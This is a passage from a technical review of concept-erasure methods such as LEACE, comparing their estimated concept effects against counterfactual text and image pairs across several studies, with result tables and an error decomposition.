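A migraine patient with mild light sensitivity, no congestion and headache noise of −0.4 has a headache score of 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.6, which rounds to a mild headache. Without the light sensitivity, the score is 0.3, which rounds to no headache. The counterfactual post therefore omits both symptoms, but the patient still has migraine, because symptoms do not cause the disease in this model. GPT-4o writes both posts from the same narrative template, which another language model abstracted from a real post on a medical forum.

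Toker and colleagues ran LEACE only on these posts because a symptom, unlike gender, can be absent. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 to predict the disease and compared the change LEACE caused in each model's output with the change in output between the two posts of a pair. The study reports no LEACE results for its other two models, GPT-4o and Llama.

In the overall results, LEACE had an effect error of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46, compared with 0.36 and 0.75 for matching posts by their representations in a fine-tuned encoder. These figures are not directly comparable, because the matching figures average all five models and LEACE could edit only three. The table compares the methods on those three models, listing effect error (lower is better) and then order-faithfulness (higher is better).

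| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.46 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.47 |
| Matching on predicted symptoms | 0.43 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.70 |
| Matching on a fine-tuned encoder | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.79 |

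The gap is wider when the methods are compared on equal terms. The encoder used for matching is a DeBERTa trained to predict the disease, which probably explains part of the very low error of matching with it on DeBERTa. On the other two models, this method still easily beats erasure. Matching on predicted symptoms does too, except that LEACE comes close to its error on T5.

LEACE looked somewhat better at ranking the seven symptoms by their average effect. It put 14 of the 21 pairs of symptoms in the right order for DeBERTa, 12 for T5 and 13 for Qwen-2.5, while guessing would get about half right. Matching on the fine-tuned encoder did better, with 19, 17 and 18 pairs in the right order.

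### Why LEACE may have done so badly

Correlated symptoms are one likely reason. By the model's equations, nearly half of the posts with light sensitivity also mention dizziness, compared with 20 to 28 per cent of the others, depending on whether the noise terms are given as standard deviations or variances. Neither symptom causes the other, but migraine causes both. The difference between the class means for light sensitivity, which LEACE has to remove, therefore includes some dizziness.

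The ranking for DeBERTa fits this explanation. The symptoms with the largest true effects were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness. LEACE's top three were dizziness, light sensitivity and headache, the three typical symptoms of migraine, although headache had only the fifth largest true effect. This is weak evidence because it comes from one ranking of only seven symptoms.

LEACE's errors may also come from its reference point, because it moves samples towards the mean of all posts instead of the mean of posts without the symptom. If half of the posts mention a symptom, a post that mentions it moves on average only half the distance between the class means. If a fifth mention it, such a post moves four-fifths of the distance. LEACE thus underestimates the effects of common symptoms more than those of rare ones, and can rank the effects in the wrong order.

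It is also unclear which layer LEACE was applied to. The appendix says the eraser was computed from the model's final layer but applied at the "embedding layer", which normally means the first. If it means the first layer here, LEACE was unlikely to work, because there is no reason to expect a direction that represents dizziness in the last layer to represent it in the first. But the wording may just be loose, since people also call the final representation an embedding.

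Toker and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a post before fitting the eraser. LEACE is an affine map, so erasing the concept from every token's vector and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then erasing. The guarantee therefore holds for the average, but a classifier given only one token's vector may still detect the symptom.

Sample size could also be a problem. The benchmark sets aside 500 texts for fitting the explanation methods, but each of the three models has at least 768 dimensions. If LEACE were fitted on only those texts, its least-squares probe could fit their labels perfectly and still predict badly on new texts. LEACE would then move the new texts' representations by erratic amounts.

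The paper doesn't report whether LEACE was scored only on changes to "absent". Each symptom has three levels, so there are six possible changes, and only two end in "absent". Erasure cannot estimate the effect of turning a mild fever into a strong one.

The test is good evidence that a standard eraser, applied in a way that seems reasonable, can estimate a concept's effects less accurately than retrieving three similar texts. It is much weaker evidence about how well a projection would do with a direction taken from counterfactual pairs, the right reference point and a carefully chosen layer.

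### Filling in what the projection removed

Lemberger and Saillenfest tested a more careful choice of reference point. They project out the difference between the class means, which leaves a vector $x_\perp$, and then predict the missing coordinate from the coordinates that remain:

$$x' = x_\perp + v\,(a + m\cdot x_\perp).$$

A linear regression on samples with the desired concept value gives the number $a$ and the vector $m$. If the missing coordinate doesn't depend on the rest of the vector, $m$ is zero and the formula reduces to an orthogonal projection to the mean of those samples. The method can also switch a concept between two values.

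The counterfactual pairs came from 40,000 generated two-sentence texts about a named person's mood. Changing the name and pronouns turns a text about a woman into one about a man, or changes the race that the name suggests. A linear mood classifier was trained on BERT representations, once with balanced data and once with skewed data. In the data skewed by gender, 80 per cent of the joyful texts and 20 per cent of the others were about women.

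Probes for the concept predicted the same gender for the edited vector and the true counterpart in 94 to 95 per cent of cases, and the same race in 91 to 92 per cent. The mood classifier's predictions for the two vectors matched less often. Distances in the table are total variation distances between the classifier's output probabilities for the two vectors, averaged over the pairs.

| Concept and training data | Same mood predicted | Edited vector to true counterpart | Unedited vector to true counterpart |
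|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 82.7% | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Gender, skewed | 71.8% | 0.237 | 0.225 |
| Race, balanced | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Race, skewed | 73.9% | 0.228 | 0.192 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest report the last column as the average size of the true effect, which is also the error from leaving the representation unchanged. Compared with that baseline, the edit did no better on balanced data and somewhat worse on skewed data.

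This result is weaker evidence against the edit than it seems. Gender is of little use to a classifier trained on balanced data, and the edit changed its output by only 0.013 on average. Replacing the name and pronouns in the text changed it by 0.159, but much of that change probably comes from the new name. An edit to the concept alone can't predict the effect of a new name, so all the errors in the table include some of this noise. A control that swaps one woman's name for another's would measure how much.

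For the skewed classifier, the reported correlation between estimated and true effects of gender was above 0.75 over 66 per cent of the samples. But those samples were selected by how close the edited vector's output was to the true counterpart's, so someone without the true counterparts would not know which estimates to trust.

The method did better on CEBaB. The table shows how many stars the predicted rating changed on average, first with the human edit and then with the edited representation.

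| Aspect | Negative to positive | Negative to unmentioned | Positive to unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 / 2.15 | 0.93 / 0.86 | −0.81 / −0.57 |
| Service | 1.36 / 2.02 | 0.84 / 0.85 | −0.42 / −0.37 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 / 1.73 | 0.76 / 1.15 | −0.45 / −0.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.46 / 0.20 | −0.19 / −0.24 |

The estimated effects all have the right sign, and many are close to the right size. The largest overestimate is for changing service from bad to good. This is the error one would expect from a direction based on class means if diners who like the service also tend to like the food.

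Effects on individual reviews were harder to estimate. The edit's average Euclidean error was 0.71, compared with 0.81 for matching and 0.93 for random guesses, but matching had a slightly lower cosine distance (0.83 against 0.87, where random guesses score 1.00). The edit therefore estimated the size of an effect better than how it was spread over the five ratings. The differences between the edit and matching are small compared with the variation between training runs.

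Results on both datasets suggest that a better reference point improves averages but can't correct the estimate for a single text. The running example has the same limitation. After the projection along $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, A's remaining coordinate is exactly average for concept-free samples, so the regression fills in the average and A still ends up at C instead of B.

### Court summaries in several languages

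Erasure works far better when the concept is almost independent of the content. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) erased a document's language or source from its embedding, a single vector meant to represent its content. People use these vectors to search and sort documents, but the vectors of two German texts on different subjects may be closer together than those of a German text and its French translation.

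Each pair consists of two documents about the same event. Some pairs are summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian, and others are summaries of United States Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and the legal sites LexisNexis and Oyez. For each pairing of languages or sources, the researchers combined up to 1,024 document pairs with unpaired documents, fitted LEACE to remove the language or source, and then looked up each document's nearest neighbour. The score is the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was their counterpart. This is a relative version of the collapse test, since an eraser that moved every document to the same point would fail it.

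They tried ten embedding models. The results for one of the larger ones, the multilingual E5-large, are typical of the E5 family:

| Pairing | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| German and Italian | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| German and French | 0.300 | 0.852 |
| French and Italian | 0.831 | 0.983 |
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.209 | 0.381 |
| LexisNexis and Oyez | 0.636 | 0.791 |
| Oyez and Wikipedia | 0.489 | 0.792 |

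Erasure improved all ten models on all six pairings, but it can't create an alignment that a model never learned. MiniLM, a small model, hardly ever matched German with Italian summaries before erasure, and its score rose only from 0.003 to 0.023.

The design of the Swiss data explains why this case is so favourable. Each paired decision appears once in each language, so the difference between the two class means equals the average difference within pairs. For the unpaired decisions, the researchers dropped one of the two versions at random, which keeps language and content nearly independent. As a result, the difference of means contains almost no counterpart to the extra (0, 3) that clinical vocabulary adds in the running example.

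The gains also tended to be larger where there was more to remove, as measured by the share of total variance along the embeddings' main axis of variation. Across the datasets of paired documents, the correlation was 0.79. In the German and French summaries, that axis separated the two languages almost perfectly.

Fan and colleagues fitted each eraser on the same documents they tested it on, which is a weakness. Johansson found that this can leave samples next to members of the opposite class, and here the correct answer always belongs to the opposite class. The effect might raise the scores a little by pushing away documents in the same language. But it couldn't make the correct summary stand out among nearly 2,000 in the other language, so it probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Fitting the eraser on separate documents would show how much it contributes.

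To look for side effects, the researchers tested two erasers on standard benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity. They had fitted one eraser on congressional bills and newspaper articles, and the other on the LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries. Performance stayed about the same, and on one legal task it rose from 0.197 to 0.218. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to erase a document's source from its embedding. But each eraser removed only one dimension out of hundreds, and the benchmarks had no particular connection with that dimension, so the results provide little evidence about how erasure affects features that correlate with the erased concept.

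Erasing the outlet did not improve search on a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a handful of articles. Erasure requires a mean for each outlet, and a mean of five articles mostly reflects the topics of those five. Fan and colleagues also mention an earlier study of multilingual search in which erasing the language with LEACE gave mixed results.

### Cues that have spread through the network

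These embeddings were the model's final output, so no later layer could rebuild the language. Inside a classifier, the choice of layer matters too. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used pairs of images to test how late an edit at the place where a visual cue entered can still undo the cue's influence.

The cue may be the background behind a bird or an object next to a car. For each image they construct a second version without the cue, and run both through the same network. At one layer, they take the vectors at the cue's location in the original and replace them with the corresponding vectors from the cue-free image. Then they let the network finish. If $z$ is the original score of the predicted class, $z_0$ its score on the cue-free image, and $z_l$ its score after the replacement at layer $l$, the share of the effect that the replacement undoes is

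$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_0}.$$

Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 3 without it. A replacement that lowers the score to 4 has undone 80 per cent of the effect.

In early layers the replacement works. Deeper in the network, $W_l$ drops below a threshold and stays there, which Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in. Across two datasets and two architectures (ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), the median lock-in depth was between 0.57 and 0.66 of the way through the network. Between 86 and 93 per cent of image pairs showed a stable lock-in, but the depth varied a good deal from image to image.

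In 80 to 89 per cent of pairs, the difference between the two images' representations became less concentrated at the cue's original location before replacing the vectors there stopped giving control.

This experiment replaces the hidden states at one location with the true cue-free vectors, whereas a projection normally removes the same direction from every location. A projection in a late layer might therefore still remove a cue that has moved elsewhere in the image, if the cue still lies along that direction. The paper is a new preprint and includes only the pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the score.

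Still, it suggests erasing a local concept before it has spread, probably in the first half of the network. Erasing too early is also risky, because when Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT's early layers, the later layers recovered much of it. The best depth probably varies by concept, so it is worth trying several layers and comparing the outputs with those of the true counterparts.

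A fixed layer may be good enough in practice. Wang and Lu also trained a module that reconstructs the cue-free vectors when no cue-free image is available. On bird photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 75.8 to 91.4 per cent when the module worked at the best fixed layer, and to 93.8 per cent when it chose a layer for each image.

### Finding out why an erasure failed

Counterfactual pairs can also help locate the cause of a failure. A useful first test is to replace the entire vector where the eraser works with the counterpart's vector, then run the rest of the network. If this doesn't reproduce the counterpart's output, the concept's effects have already spread to other positions or bypassed this layer, and no eraser at this place can succeed. The next options are to erase at an earlier layer, at all positions, or at several layers at once.

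If the swap works, the fault lies in the edited vector. Let $x$ be a with-concept sample, $\tilde x$ its true counterpart, and $d_\perp$ the part of $x - \tilde x$ that is perpendicular to $v$. An orthogonal projection $e$ to the coordinate $c$ leaves $d_\perp$ as it is and gets the coordinate along $v$ wrong by $c - v\cdot\tilde x$. Averaged over many pairs, the squared error is therefore

$$E\|e(x) - \tilde x\|^2 = \underbrace{(c - E[v\cdot\tilde x])^2}_{\text{reference point}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(v\cdot\tilde x)}_{\text{other features}} + \underbrace{E\|d_\perp\|^2}_{\text{direction}}.$$

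The table shows this calculation for the running example, with the usual variances of 4 and 1 and a concept that always adds (4, 0).

| Edit of the with-concept samples | Reference point | Other features | Direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project along (0.8, 0.6) to $c = 2.2$ | 3.24 | 2.92 | 5.76 | 11.92 |
| Project along (0.8, 0.6) to $c = 4$ | 0 | 2.92 | 5.76 | 8.68 |
| Project along (1, 0) to $c = 2$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
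| Subtract (4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing gives an error of 16, so the usual projection to the concept-free mean removes only a quarter of it.

**A wrong direction** leaves a large $d_\perp$. If $d_\perp$ points the same way in most pairs, one fix is to replace $v$ with the average difference within pairs, estimated on separate data. If it points in many different ways, the concept doesn't move all samples along one line, and erasing it may take several directions or a nonlinear eraser such as MUtE. Paraphrases that keep the concept should go through the same calculation, because rewriting a text also contributes to $d_\perp$.

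**A wrong reference point** produces a consistent gap between $c$ and the counterparts' average coordinate. Setting $c$ to that average fixes this. In the running example, the average is 4 rather than the concept-free mean of 2.2, because the counterparts of women's biographies keep their clinical vocabulary.

**Loss of correlated features** appears in the variance term. The counterparts differ along $v$ for reasons other than the concept, and a projection deletes all of those differences. To identify the features involved, one can check which labelled features predict $v\cdot\tilde x$, or whether the edit changes the output of a probe for them. SPLINCE can protect a labelled feature. Without labels, one can fill in the coordinate by regression, as Lemberger and Saillenfest do. In the example, this lowers the variance term from 2.92 to 1.92. One can also subtract the average pair difference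 from the with-concept samples instead of projecting them, which preserves all the differences among them. This requires knowing which samples contain the concept, and it is exact only if the concept moves every sample by the same amount.

A feature correlated with the concept can also skew the direction, as clinical vocabulary does here. The damage then appears mainly under "direction", and using the pair difference corrects it.

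It is risky to correct one of these errors and stop, because they can cancel in the output. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the error in the score is

$$w\cdot(e(x) - \tilde x) = (w\cdot v)(c - v\cdot\tilde x) + w\cdot d_\perp.$$

For sample A, $d_\perp$ is (1.44, −1.92). With $c = 2.2$, the projection estimated the concept effect perfectly for the classifier that guesses gender from the first coordinate, because the error from the reference point (−1.44) and the error from the direction (+1.44) cancel. Moving the reference point to 4 brings the edited vector closer to the true counterpart and reduces the nurse classifier's error from 3 to 1.92, but raises the gender classifier's error from 0 to 1.44.
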